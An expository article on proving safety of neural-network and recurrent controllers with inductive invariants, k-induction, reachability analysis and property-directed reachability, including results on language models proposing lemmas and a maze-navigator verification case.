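# Inductive invariants and reachability analysis for verifying AI agents and recurrent controllers

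## Background on agents, reachable states and invariants

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets its specification. For an AI agent, the proof has to cover a sequence of decisions. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, observes the result and acts again, and an action that is harmless by itself can lead to a state from which no later action can prevent harm. For example, a car closing slightly too fast on the car ahead may already be unable to brake in time, even though it has not hit anything yet.

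Reachability analysis and inductive invariants are two ways to prove that an agent never reaches a bad state. Reachability analysis computes the states the agent can reach and checks whether any of them are bad. An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every state the agent can start in and that no single step leaves. If the set contains no bad states, the agent never reaches one, however long it runs.

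### The agent and its environment as a transition system

Both methods start from a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a set of initial states and a rule that determines which states can follow each state. A state must include everything that affects what can happen next. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) uses a counter as its smallest example. The counter's state is an integer s, which starts at 0, increases by one at each step and returns to 0 after 3. A run of a system is a sequence of states in which each state is a successor of the one before. The counter's run is 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1 and so on.

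In the second version of the counter, a neural network controls when the counter resets. The network takes s as input and outputs a number a. The environment then sets s to 0 if a is zero or more, and adds one to s if a is negative. This example has the parts of any agent. The network's input is its observation, a is its action, and the new value of s is the successor. The network and environment form a closed loop, since each one's output is the other's input. Here the observation is the whole state of the environment, but more often it is only some function of the state, such as a camera image or a distance reading.

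In a real environment, the same action can have different results, for example because a wheel slips or another driver brakes. To model this, a non-deterministic transition system allows several successors for one state and action. It assigns them no probabilities, and a proof must hold for every successor, however unlikely. Zhou and Tripakis also require at least one successor for every state and action. Without this requirement, a state with no successors would trivially pass any check on its successors.

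The network in that counter has no memory: the same observation always yields the same action. So the action needs no place in the state, and one can substitute the network's function for a and keep only s. A recurrent network is different. It carries a list of numbers, its hidden state h, from each step to the next, and its action depends on h as well as on the observation o. Writing e for the state of the environment, one step of the closed loop is

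h′ = g(h, o),  a = π(h′),  e′ ∈ Env(e, a),

where the prime marks the next value, g and π are the two parts of the network, and Env(e, a) is the set of successors that the environment allows. The state of the whole system is now the pair (e, h).

Suppose the network in the counter example cannot see s and has to count for itself. Its memory h starts at 0. At each step it outputs −1 and adds 1 to h, except when h is 3, in which case it outputs 1 and resets h to 0. The counter still runs 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, but the value of s alone no longer determines its next value. From s = 3, the counter resets if h is 3 and goes on to 4 if h is 0. The second case never occurs in a run from the start, because s and h are always equal in such a run. A proof that rules it out therefore has to relate the state of the environment to the network's memory. In a trained network, h is usually a long vector of real numbers,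 and the weights don't come with an equation like s = h.

### Safety, reachable states and over-approximation

A safety property requires that some specified bad thing never happens, such as a car touching the one ahead or a robot entering a wall. Any violation occurs at a definite step, after finitely many others. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the robot reaching the exit. Pnueli (1977) reduced the prevalent notions of program correctness to two concepts of this kind, which he called invariance and eventuality. The difference matters in practice because a robot that never moves can satisfy the safety property without ever reaching the exit. Adding a deadline turns arrival into a safety property, because a late robot fails at an identifiable moment.

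A state is reachable if some run from an initial state gets to it, and an invariant is a property that holds in every reachable state. The reachable states of the first counter are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so "s is at least 0" and "s lies between 0 and 3" are both invariants. Proving a safety property written as a set of safe states means proving that the set contains every reachable state.

We can list the reachable states of a system with only four states. But positions and speeds are real numbers, and a computer can seldom compute the exact reachable set of a controller that uses them. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. If it contains an unsafe state, the system may still be safe, because that state may not be reachable. Simulation visits only states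 that are reachable in the simulated model, but it may miss others, so even a million safe runs don't prove that the next one will be safe.

How far ahead the proof extends is a separate matter. Bounded verification covers a fixed number of steps and unbounded verification covers all of them. The usual bounded technique for programs and circuits is bounded model checking, which Bradley (2013), in *Incremental, Inductive Model Checking*, sums up as "Just Unroll". It writes out k copies of the transition rule in a row and has a solver look for values that satisfy

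Init(x₀) ∧ Next(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ Next(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬Safe(xₖ).

Bounded model checking searches for a run of k steps from an initial state to an unsafe one. If there is none, k increases by one. In a system with finitely many states, no new state can appear beyond some k, so the search can stop there with a full proof. In practice, that k can be too large to reach. Bradley's *Understanding IC3* describes bounded model checking as good at finding errors but "practically incomplete". A bounded proof is still the right kind for a task that ends after a known number of steps, such as a game with a move limit, but a cruise controller has no such limit.

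### The three conditions of an inductive proof

An inductive invariant gives an unbounded proof without following any run. Let I be a set of states. The proof consists of three checks:

1. Every initial state is in I.
2. Every successor of every state in I is in I.
3. Every state in I is safe.

Let x₀, x₁, x₂, … be any run. The first condition ensures that x₀ is in I. The second ensures that if xₜ is in I, then so is xₜ₊₁, whichever successor the environment produces. By induction, every state of the run is in I, so every state is safe by the third condition. None of the conditions depends on the number of steps, so a check on single steps can cover an endless run.

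Manna and Pnueli (1984), in *Adequate Proof Principles for Invariance and Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, work through an example in which several programs share a resource and a variable y counts the free units. A program can take a unit, which lowers y by one, only when y > 0. It can return a unit at any time, which raises y by one. The programs run concurrently, and their instructions can interleave in any order. To prove that y never becomes negative, let I be the set of states with y ≥ 0. The first condition holds because y starts at zero or more. The second holds because y > 0 implies y − 1 ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 implies y + 1 ≥ 0, and no other instruction changes y. The third holds because I is the safe set itself. The proof covers every possible order of instructions, however long the programs run.

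The second condition, the induction step, is where the work lies. For a closed loop with a memoryless network f, Zhou and Tripakis write it as

(I(s) ∧ a = f(s) ∧ Env(s, a, s′)) ⇒ I(s′).

The condition requires that if s is in I, the network outputs action a in state s, and the environment can move from s to s′ under a, then s′ is also in I. For a recurrent network, (s, h) replaces s. The condition applies to every state in I, including states that no run reaches, so a true invariant can fail it. For example, the first counter never reaches 5, but "s is not 5" is not inductive because state 4 satisfies it and steps to 5.

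Despite such failures, the method is strong enough in principle to verify any safe system. Peled, Kroening and colleagues (2026), in *Large Lemma Miners*, state that a system is safe exactly when some inductive invariant exists inside the safe set. If the system is safe, let I be the set of reachable states. It contains the initial states, every successor of a reachable state is reachable, and all of its states are safe by assumption. It is also the smallest inductive invariant, since any other must contain every reachable state, so every inductive invariant is an over-approximation of the reachable set. Someone still has to find an invariant simple enough to write down and check, usually by strengthening the safety property, which means adding conditions until the result is inductive. Manna and Pnueli (1995), in *Invariance*, call finding the stronger assertion the creative step.

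The method long predates its use on neural networks. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) recounts that Alan Turing proposed in 1949 that programmers attach assertions to a routine so that a checker could verify them one by one. In *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, Floyd (1967) attached a proposition to each connection in a flowchart and argued by induction on the number of commands executed, crediting the idea to Perlis and Gorn. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare (1969) gave a rule for loops in program text, which states that an assertion preserved by one pass through the loop is still true after any number of passes. Manna and Pnueli recommended the same principle for concurrent programs and noted that it was not new. Hardware engineers use it today. For circuit designs, Peled and colleagues have language models suggest the strengthening, meaning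 the extra assertions needed to make a property inductive. They discard bad suggestions with a bounded search of 30 steps and accept as proof only a set of assertions that passes the induction check.

### Networks and solvers

Most of the networks verified in this way are ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and, at least in the hidden layers, applies ReLU(x) = max(0, x) to every entry. A unit is either off, with output 0, or on, passing its input through unchanged. If we know which units are on, the whole network is a linear function and easy to analyse, but n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off to consider.

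Three kinds of solver handle these combinations. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a formula that mixes logic with arithmetic and looks for values that make it true. To check an induction step, one gives the solver the step's negation, which is true if some state in I has a successor outside I. If no values satisfy this formula, the step holds.

Mixed-integer linear programming, or MILP, works with linear inequalities in which some variables may take only whole values. It can encode a ReLU unit exactly. Suppose a unit's input x lies somewhere between l < 0 and u > 0, so that it is undecided whether the unit is on. The encoding adds a variable δ that is 0 or 1, and the inequalities

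y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ uδ,  y ≤ x − l(1 − δ)

force the output y to equal max(0, x). The solver then searches over the values of the δ's, in the worst case over all of them, and the environment has to fit into linear inequalities as well.

Bound propagation avoids the search by computing a lower and an upper bound for every unit, layer by layer. This is fast, but the bounds are loose. For example, if two units both compute max(0, x) for the same x between −1 and 1, their difference is always 0. Plain interval bounds only show that each output lies between 0 and 1, so they put the difference between −1 and 1. Refined versions track some of the dependencies between units. Bound propagation also supplies the l and u that the MILP encoding needs, so tools often combine the two.

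None of these can be used as is to check the induction step for a closed loop. Zhou and Tripakis report that general SMT solvers typically fail because the network is too large and complex, while specialised network verifiers can handle the network but not its environment, particularly a non-deterministic one.

A verification method is sound if every system it verifies as safe is safe, and complete if it always determines whether a system is safe. Floyd drew much the same distinction for his rules about programs, using "consistent" instead of "sound". He required consistency, and preferred completeness where it was possible. Network verification has kept those priorities. Bound propagation is sound but incomplete. MILP, given exact arithmetic and enough time, is sound and complete for questions about ReLU networks with bounded inputs.

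However, that completeness covers only whether a given set I is inductive. A solver that decides every induction step exactly may find that I is not inductive, but the system may still be safe, as Bradley notes in his 2013 slides, and a different I may prove it.

### What a proof is about

The proof covers only the transition system as modelled. If the model limits how hard the car ahead can brake and gives the controller exact distances, the proof does not cover harder braking or sensor noise. The modeller can allow for both by adding successors and observations. This makes the result more useful, but each addition creates another possible way to leave I that the induction step has to rule out, and a model that allows every behaviour usually admits no proof.

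Hoare described the same gap between theorem and machine in ordinary programs, writing that a proof of correctness holds provided that the implementation conforms to the axioms used in it. His example was integer overflow. When a sum exceeds the largest number a computer can represent, the machine may stop, stay at the maximum or wrap round to zero. All three behaviours satisfy his nine basic axioms for non-negative integers, yet a program can give different results under each. Neural networks have a similar problem, since a solver may use exact real arithmetic while the deployed network computes with rounded numbers.

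The proof also applies only to a network with the same weights and architecture. Further training changes the function f in the induction step. The old set I may still work for the new network and is a sensible first candidate, but this is unproven until someone reruns the check.

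## Why the induction step is checked over reachable states and not over all states

An induction step can fail because of a state that no run reaches, as with the counter and the property "s is not 5". Recurrent controllers are prone to this because a safety property usually constrains the environment but not the hidden state.

### A controller with one number of memory

The system below is an illustration, small enough to check by hand. Its environment is a single number x, and its recurrent network has a single hidden number h. In each step,

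x′ = 0.5x + 0.5h,  h′ = ReLU(0.5x).

At each step, x becomes the average of the old x and h, and h becomes half the old x, or 0 if the old x is negative. Every run starts with x between 0 and 1 and h = 0, and a state is safe when x is at most 1. For example, from x = 1 and h = 0, x goes to 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and on towards 0.

Suppose we try the safety property as the inductive invariant. The candidate set then contains every pair (x, h) with x ≤ 1, including x = 1, h = 10. The successor of that pair has x = 5.5, so the induction step fails. A state inside the candidate set whose successor is outside it is called a counterexample to induction. This one doesn't show that the system is unsafe, because the memory h never gets close to 10.

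Su, Bu and colleagues (2026) explain in *CIll* that if a property is an invariant, every counterexample to its induction step must be unreachable. Otherwise a run could reach the counterexample state, take one more step and violate the property. But a solver that returns such a counterexample doesn't determine whether the state is reachable, so the system may be unsafe, or the property may only need strengthening.

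Here the candidate invariant needs to be strengthened with the conditions that h is between 0 and 1 and that x is at least 0, which make the candidate set a square with sides of length 1. x′ is the average of two numbers between 0 and 1, so it stays in that range. The new memory h′ is at most 0.5, so it stays in range too. The square contains the initial states and every state in it is safe, which completes the proof.

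The induction step relies mainly on the condition h ≤ 1, which keeps x small. But h ≤ 1 is not inductive on its own, because x = 10 would give h′ = 5, so the step also requires the upper bound on x to keep the memory h small. The step would hold without the two lower bounds, but they make the set bounded, which a MILP encoding requires.

### Three other proofs of the same property

Instead of adding a condition, k-induction assumes that the property has already held for several steps. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, developed the idea for finite state machines. The base case requires the property P to hold in the first k states of every run. The induction step requires that any k consecutive states satisfying P lead only to states that satisfy P:

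P(s₀) ∧ Next(s₀, s₁) ∧ P(s₁) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁) ∧ Next(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ⇒ P(sₖ).

The sequence can start anywhere, not just in an initial state. With k = 1, this is ordinary induction.

In the example, k = 2 is enough. Suppose two consecutive states both have x ≤ 1. By the second state, the network has overwritten the earlier value of h with ReLU(0.5x), so h is at most 0.5. The next x is therefore at most 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The base case also holds, since x starts at 1 or less and halves in the first step. Assuming two consecutive safe states rules out the memory value of 10 in the second state without an explicit bound on h.

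Reachability analysis gives another proof by computing sets of states forward from the initial states, which form the box with x in [0, 1] and h = 0. After one step, x and h both lie in [0, 0.5]. A second step gives x in [0, 0.5] and h in [0, 0.25], which is inside the box from step 1. The search can stop there because no step leaves the union of the initial box and the box from step 1.

The reachability computation stops only because the boxes over-approximate the reachable states. The exact states satisfy h = x after one step, h = x/2 after two, h = 2x/3 after three, h = 3x/5 after four, and so on. Each step produces a line segment with a new slope, so an exact computation would never stop finding new states.

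The last proof instead starts with the whole state space and shrinks it. Suppose the model confines x and h to [0, 10]. After one step from anywhere in that square, h is at most 5, and after two steps, x is at most 7.5. The bound on x falls to 1.14 after 11 steps and 0.92 after 12. Every state 12 or more steps into a run is therefore safe, wherever the run began. A bounded check from the real initial states covers the earlier steps. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) combines the growing and shrinking searches in one algorithm.

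### Memory that does not fade

If we change the second equation to h′ = h, the network keeps its memory unchanged. Since h starts at 0, it stays at 0, and x halves at every step. The system's real behaviour is simpler than before, but two of the proofs no longer work.

k-induction now fails for every k, because however many consecutive safe states we assume, some value of h produces that many and then an unsafe one. If x starts at 0 and h = 1 + 2⁻ᵏ, then after n steps x = h(1 − 2⁻ⁿ), which is still below 1 after k steps and exceeds 1 at the next. With k = 3, h is 1.125 and x takes the values 0, 0.56, 0.84, 0.98 and 1.05.

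Shrinking the set also fails, because the state x = 10, h = 10 is its own successor and so remains in the set after any number of steps. Adding the condition h = 0 works immediately, because x′ is then 0.5x and h′ is 0. Growing sets forward also works, because it starts from the true initial memory.

In the original system, each step overwrites h with a function of x, so a bound on x gives a bound on h one step later. In the modified system, nothing overwrites h, and even an arbitrarily long run of safe steps does not bound h tightly enough. The proof therefore needs a separate invariant for h, as it does for any memory that does not fade.

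Ordinary programs have the same problem. Beyer, Dangl and Wendler (2015), in *Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants*, describe a loop in which a variable s cycles through 1, 2, 3 and 4. The program adds 1 to counter x1 when s is 1 and to counter x2 when s is 2, and checks that the counters are equal each time s returns to 1. Although four steps make a full cycle, k-induction alone cannot prove this for k = 4 or any other k, because the induction step also covers states with s = −k, x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. From there, s climbs for k steps without triggering the check and then reaches 1 with unequal counters. These states are unreachable, since no run makes s negative, but the induction step does not exclude them.

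Adding the invariant s ≥ 1, which a quick analysis of each variable's range can find, makes 4-induction succeed. If we also know that s is at most 4 and that the counters are equal whenever s is not 2, then k = 2 is enough. Adding that x1 = x2 + 1 when s is 2 makes ordinary induction work. *Safety Verification and Refutation by k-invariants and k-induction* (2015) describes a trade-off between finding invariants and checking them, since a larger k allows a simpler invariant but makes each check harder. For a neural controller, the check contains k copies of the network, although people have still used k-induction on a real controller that manages Internet congestion.

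For a safe system with finitely many states, some k always suffices if the check considers only sequences in which no state repeats. This restriction doesn't hide any reachable unsafe state, because removing the loops from a run to an unsafe state leaves a shorter run to the same state. With finitely many states, sequences without repeats have a maximum length, and once k exceeds it, no counterexample can exist. Bradley notes that the required k is sometimes small but can be prohibitively large. When the memory is a real number, there may be no such k. In the modified example, x rises at every step, so none of the counterexamples repeats a state.

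### Which set the check needs

Let R be the set of reachable states and C the set over which we check that a safe state has only safe successors:

(s ∈ C ∧ Safe(s) ∧ Next(s, s′)) ⇒ Safe(s′).

If C contains all of R and the initial states are safe, passing this check proves the system safe, because every state along a run is in C and safety carries over from each state to the next. The set of all states contains R, so a check over all states is sound, but it rejects many safe systems, as it did with x = 1 and h = 10.

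If C leaves out some reachable states, the check is unsound. Suppose the example's network stored ReLU(4x) instead of ReLU(0.5x), and someone checked the induction step only for h = 0, its initial value. The check would pass, since x′ = 0.5x when h = 0. But a run from x = 1 would have h = 4 after one step and x = 2.25 after two.

Beyer and colleagues report that ESBMC, a verifier for C programs, made this kind of error. Its induction step let only the variables in the loop's exit condition take arbitrary values and kept the others at their initial values. They tested it on a variant of the cycling program with a real bug, in which s can be 4 when the loop ends although the property forbids it. Because s did not appear in the loop's condition, ESBMC kept it at 1 and declared the program safe. Beyer and colleagues avoid the error by adding a fact to the induction step only after a separate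 analysis has proved it.

Checking the induction step over exactly the reachable set R would be sound and complete, since the reachable set of a safe system is itself an inductive invariant. But anyone who already has R can check it for unsafe states directly, without induction. Finding R is usually as hard as deciding whether the system is safe. Hosseini and colleagues prove that verifying unbounded specifications of recurrent agents is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case.

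In practice, C is a candidate set that contains R but is easier to describe. We also have to prove that it contains R, usually by another induction. This second proof may assume safety, just as the first assumes C. In the example, h ≤ 1 holds after a step if x ≤ 1 held before it, and x ≤ 1 holds after a step if both held before it. Bradley points out that the two conditions together form an ordinary inductive invariant, so the reasoning is not circular, although it looks that way.

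### Finding a strengthening by hand or from a template

Manna and Pnueli gave two strategies for proving a property that is not inductive. One is to replace it with a stronger assertion. The other, which they preferred where it applies, is to prove simpler invariants first and use them in the main proof. Bradley illustrates the difference with two small loops that both start from x = y = 1, where the aim is to prove y ≥ 1.

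The first loop replaces x with x + 1 and y with y + x. The induction step for y ≥ 1 fails because x might be negative. But x ≥ 0 is inductive by itself, and once we have proved it, we can prove y ≥ 1. In the second loop, both variables become x + y, so neither x ≥ 0 nor y ≥ 1 is inductive without a bound on the other variable. We have to propose both together, or at least assume y ≥ 1 while proving x ≥ 0. The recurrent example is like the second loop, as closed loops often are, because the memory and the environment affect each other.

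A template automates part of the search. We fix the form of the missing condition and let a solver choose the numbers. For the recurrent example, a linear template is

ax + bh + c ≥ 0.

Bradley describes using linear programming to find values of a, b and c for which the condition is inductive. Listing every such condition would describe the reachable states as tightly as the template allows, which is often much more than the proof needs. A counterexample to induction narrows the search because the condition must also exclude that state. For the counterexample x = 1, h = 10, the solver must also satisfy a + 10b + c < 0. One solution is a = 0, b = −1 and c = 1, which gives the condition h ≤ 1. The template limits the search, so if no single linear condition excludes the state, the solver finds nothing, even though a curved boundary or a combination of several conditions might work.

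### Property-directed reachability

Property-directed reachability, which Bradley introduced under the name IC3, searches for the strengthening one counterexample at a time. It keeps a sequence of sets called frames, F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. F₀ is the set of initial states, and each later frame Fᵢ contains every state that a run can reach in at most i steps, and usually others. The algorithm repeats the following steps:

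1. Ask a solver whether any state in the last frame has an unsafe successor.
2. If there is such a state s, try to prove that no state in the previous frame leads to s. If this succeeds, add a condition, or lemma, that excludes s and as many similar states as possible.
3. If some state in the previous frame does lead to s, try to exclude that state first, working back through the frames. If the search reaches an initial state, it has found a real run to an unsafe state.
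4. Once the last frame has no unsafe successors, add a new frame and carry forward every lemma that still holds after another step.

If two neighbouring frames become equal, no step leaves that frame. It is then an inductive invariant and the proof is complete.

The original algorithm works on circuits, whose states are lists of bits, but the recurrent example can illustrate the same steps. Let F₁ be the safe set x ≤ 1. The solver returns x = 1, h = 10 as a state with an unsafe successor. No initial state leads to it, because h is at most 0.5 after one step. The algorithm could exclude just that state, but then the solver could return h = 9.9, then h = 9.8, and the search might never end. If the algorithm instead adds the more general lemma h ≤ 1, no state left in F₁ has an unsafe successor. The lemma also holds after another step, so F₂ equals F₁ and the search ends with the invariant x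 ≤ 1 and h ≤ 1.

Each query covers a single step, so the solver avoids the long unrolled formulas of bounded model checking and k-induction. The frames can also converge much sooner than the exact reachable sets. *Property-Directed Reachability as Abstract Interpretation in the Monotone Theory* (2021) gives systems for which exact forward search takes a number of rounds exponential in the system's size, while a variant of the algorithm needs exponentially fewer frames. In some cases the standard algorithm converges even sooner than that variant because its frames are looser.

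The method can still fail because of the form its lemmas take. In hardware, a lemma is normally a clause, a statement that at least one of several bits has a given value. Su and colleagues describe a small circuit that adds three inputs in two different orders and should get the same total. The proof needs only the equality of two intermediate sums, r1 + r2 = r3 + r4, which an engineer could see from the code. Expressing this equality takes eight clauses for the lowest bit alone, and because of the carries, the total grows exponentially with the width of the numbers. Su and colleagues note that 46 cases at the 2025 Hardware Model Checking Competition were not solved by any tool that took part.

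### Language models that propose lemmas

A language model can read the source code of a design and directly suggest a fact such as r1 + r2 = r3 + r4. Peled and colleagues, who first posted their study in 2025, tested how often such suggestions lead to a proof. Their 109 tasks each pair a hardware design with a property, and many of the designs are translations of short C programs. One design is an arbiter, a circuit that shares a resource between two clients. Its property is that if the second client requests the resource while the first has it, the second gets it next. This property is true but not inductive, because in an unreachable state where both clients hold the resource and both are requesting it, the circuit would take it away from the second. Adding the lemma that the two clients never hold the resource together excludes this state, so the induction step succeeds.

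The researchers used GPT-5 and five Claude models in two ways. In one, they sent the same prompt up to five times and pooled the suggestions. In the other, which they call agentic, they gave a model up to seven rounds and reported after each which of its lemmas had held. After the 30-step search removed bad suggestions, a conventional checker combined the rest. It started with those that were inductive by themselves and continued until a combination proved the property or the list ran out. It tried only combinations taken from the top of the list, so it could miss a valid proof among the suggestions.

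The agentic setup solved 98 of the 109 tasks and the pooled setup solved 90, counting a task as solved if any of the six models solved it under any prompt. The best single model, Claude 4.7 Opus, solved 94 in the agentic setup and 88 in the pooled setup. The worked examples in the prompts came from some of the tasks, and without those tasks and their close variants the overall success rate was 84%. Of the 6,251 lemmas that Claude 4.7 Opus proposed in the agentic setup, 5,025 held for 30 steps but only 2,093 were inductive on their own.

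The comparison with existing tools is less favourable to the language models than the headline figures. Peled and colleagues picked out 31 challenging tasks. On nearly all of them, at least one of three conventional tools had failed to find a proof within ten minutes. With an hour per task, the language models solved 27. The commercial tools JasperGold and VC Formal solved 25 and 13, and the open-source rIC3 solved 13. But the conventional tools have different weaknesses, and together they solved 30 of the 31. The language models therefore added only one proof, and they missed an arbiter that all three tools had proved within about five seconds.

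The experiments used about 1,520 hours of machine time, 80% of it on the conventional checker. The median solved task took 85 seconds and the slowest took five hours. For one large buffer, the models found a valid strengthening but the checker ran out of time before confirming it. Eleven tasks remained unsolved in every setup. The models had particular trouble when a proof needed an additional lemma about numeric overflow or an uninitialised variable.

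The method also needs readable source code, which excludes many public benchmarks that list only a circuit's gates and connections. A trained recurrent network's weights have no variable names or comments to suggest what its memory represents, so the hardware results are weak evidence that a language model could find the invariant of a hidden state.

Researchers disagree about whether to show the models their failures. Peled and colleagues found that including counterexamples made performance worse, possibly because the messages became much longer. Su and colleagues built their system around counterexamples to induction. They first give IC3 a fixed time to finish the proof. If IC3 doesn't finish, they give the model the failing state, let it inspect the design and the trace, and ask for a lemma that excludes the state.

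With this system they verified two small processors, NERV and PicoRV32, against a formal specification of the RISC-V instruction set, which they believe no earlier model checker had done. For multiplication and division, the proof uses simplified substitute operations and does not cover the real arithmetic. A wrong lemma can pass their bounded check and waste later rounds, but it cannot produce a false proof, because the final induction check must confirm every lemma and the original property.

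## Checking a proposed invariant for a maze navigator

A proof can rely on a proposed invariant only after its induction step has been checked, and a neural network in the loop makes that check hard. Zhou and Tripakis (NASA Formal Methods, 2024) divide the check between two kinds of solver. They test this on a network that steers a point through what they call a 2D maze. The maze has no inner walls, so the task is to keep the point inside a rectangle on the way to a goal.

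The state is the point's position (x, y). The network reads the position and outputs two numbers, a and b, and the environment moves the point:

x′ = x + 0.1a,  y′ = y + 0.1b.

| Region | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Goal | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Safe region | 0.22 to 0.98 | 0.54 to 0.98 |
| Candidate invariant | 0.25 to 0.95 | 0.55 to 0.95 |

Zhou and Tripakis supplied the candidate and used the same one for every network. It contains the start box and lies inside the safe region, so only the induction step remains to be checked. This step requires the network's next move from every position in the candidate to end in the candidate. At the right-hand edge, this means x + 0.1a ≤ 0.95, so the network's output a can be at most 0.5 when x is 0.9 and at most 0 when x is 0.95. The other three edges set similar limits.

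### Why one solver is not enough

An SMT formula can express the whole induction step, but it grows with the network. Z3, the solver that Zhou and Tripakis used, took 52 seconds for a network with two layers of 32 units and 20 minutes for one with two layers of 56. With two layers of 64, it had not returned an answer after an hour.

A network verifier can handle much larger networks, but it only checks whether the outputs stay within fixed limits for a given box of inputs. The induction step does not fit this form because the limit on a depends on x. Zhou and Tripakis tried to avoid this problem by building the environment into the network, so that the output would be the new position. But the verifiers of the time generally could not add a network's input to its output. Environments with several possible successors were also a problem, because a network gives only one output for each input.

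The tools have since improved. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) treats the controller and a deterministic environment as one function and uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to check that this function maps a box into itself. The verifier also accepts functions with more inputs than outputs, so an unknown quantity with fixed limits could in principle be an extra input.

### The bridge predicate

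Zhou and Tripakis put an intermediate statement, the bridge predicate, between the network and the environment. They replace the induction step with two conditions:

Network condition: (I(s) ∧ a = f(s)) ⇒ Bridge(s, a)

Environment condition: (Bridge(s, a) ∧ Env(s, a, s′)) ⇒ I(s′)

A network verifier can check the network condition, and an SMT solver can check the environment condition, which doesn't contain the network. If both conditions hold, so does the induction step. Conversely, if the induction step holds, a suitable bridge exists, because I(s) ∧ a = f(s) is one. But that bridge puts the network back into the SMT solver's formula. A useful bridge has to be simpler than the network and still precise enough for the environment condition to hold.

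The simplest bridge would list only the actions the network can take. The earlier counter, which resets after 3, shows why this can fail. Suppose its network outputs −1 (count up) when s is 0, 1 or 2, and 1 (reset) when s is 3. The candidate 0 ≤ s ≤ 3 is inductive, but the most precise bridge that lists only outputs is "a is −1 or 1". This allows a = −1 when s = 3, which would take the counter to 4. The network never does this, but the bridge does not specify which action belongs to which state.

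A bridge that mentions inputs as well as outputs solves the problem:

(0 ≤ s ≤ 2 ∧ a = −1) ∨ (s = 3 ∧ a = 1).

Every state-action pair that satisfies this bridge leads to a value between 0 and 3. The bridge does not need to describe the network's behaviour outside that range, because the induction step starts only from states in the candidate.

The maze needs the same kind of bridge, since moving right is harmless on the left side of the rectangle and dangerous at its right edge. Zhou and Tripakis cover the candidate with boxes p₁, …, pₙ and pair each box pᵢ with limits ψᵢ on the network's outputs over that box:

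Bridge = (p₁ ∧ ψ₁) ∨ … ∨ (pₙ ∧ ψₙ).

The network condition then holds automatically, because the verifier has already proved each set of limits. The environment condition splits into n small checks, which a computer can run in parallel.

### Splitting the candidate into boxes

The algorithm decides how finely to divide the candidate. It keeps a list of boxes that still need checking, which at first contains only the whole candidate, and repeats these steps:

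1. Take a box p from the list and use bound propagation to find limits ψ on the network's outputs over p.
2. Ask the SMT solver whether every position in p, combined with every output within ψ, leads to a state in the candidate. If so, p passes, and the pair p ∧ ψ becomes part of the bridge.
3. If p does not pass, ask whether every such combination leads outside the candidate. If so, the candidate is not inductive and the algorithm stops.
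4. If neither is true, cut p in half along each dimension and put the four smaller boxes on the list.

When the list is empty, the induction step holds.

Some made-up numbers for x alone show how splitting helps. Suppose the network outputs a between −0.5 and 0.8 when x is between 0.6 and 0.95. Combining x = 0.95 with a = 0.8 gives x′ = 1.03, so the box does not pass. But the network may push right only when the point is further left. If we cut the box at x = 0.775, a might lie between −0.2 and 0.8 on the left half and between −0.5 and −0.1 on the right half. Then x′ is at most 0.855 from the left half and 0.94 from the right half, so both halves pass.

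Splitting also compensates for the looseness of bound propagation. Loose bounds can lead to extra splits but not to a wrong answer, because ψ always includes the network's actual outputs.

### Results for networks of different sizes

Zhou and Tripakis trained nine networks for the maze, each with two layers of 32 to 1,024 units. They trained nine more for a non-deterministic version in which the environment multiplies each move by a number c between 0.5 and 1. The table gives times in seconds. "Whole" means that Z3 checked the induction step in one piece, and "split" means that they used the algorithm with the bridge.

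| Network | Whole, deterministic | Split, deterministic | Number of splits | Whole, non-deterministic | Split, non-deterministic | Number of splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×32 | 51.6 | 0.73 | 12 | 39.7 | 0.83 | 14 |
| 2×40 | 113.7 | 0.70 | 13 | 296.6 | 0.66 | 13 |
| 2×48 | 410.1 | 0.52 | 10 | 3,002.2 | 0.42 | 8 |
| 2×56 | 1,203.8 | 0.42 | 8 | over an hour | 0.46 | 9 |
| 2×64 | over an hour | 0.76 | 15 | over an hour | 0.61 | 12 |
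| 2×128 | over an hour | 2.21 (refuted) | 64 | over an hour | 1.43 | 28 |
| 2×256 | over an hour | 1.68 | 27 | over an hour | 1.18 | 23 |
| 2×512 | over an hour | 3.04 | 60 | over an hour | 2.30 | 45 |
| 2×1024 | over an hour | 1.94 | 38 | over an hour | 5.23 | 102 |

The split check proved the candidate inductive for 17 of the 18 networks and refuted it for the other, taking between 0.4 and 5.2 seconds. For the deterministic 2×56 network, it was almost 2,900 times as fast as the one-piece check. The comparison is slightly uneven because the bound propagation ran on a graphics card and Z3 on an ordinary processor, but the hardware difference is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

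Proof time depends more on the number of splits than on the size of the network. In the deterministic maze, the 2×1024 network needed fewer splits than the 2×512 network and finished sooner. Each split replaces one box with four, so the 12 splits for the smallest network produced a bridge of 37 boxes. The slowest proof, with 102 splits, produced a bridge of 307 boxes.

The non-deterministic results are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. The number c can shorten a move but can't lengthen it or change its direction. The candidate is a rectangle, so if a full move starts and ends inside it, every shorter move in the same direction ends inside it too. A network therefore passes the non-deterministic check exactly when it passes the deterministic one. The experiment shows that the method can handle an environment with several successors, but it doesn't test the controller against disturbances,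 such as wind, that could push the point towards an edge.

### The network whose candidate failed

For the deterministic 2×128 network, the algorithm found a box inside the candidate from which every move leaves the candidate. The candidate is therefore not inductive for this network, but the network may still be safe.

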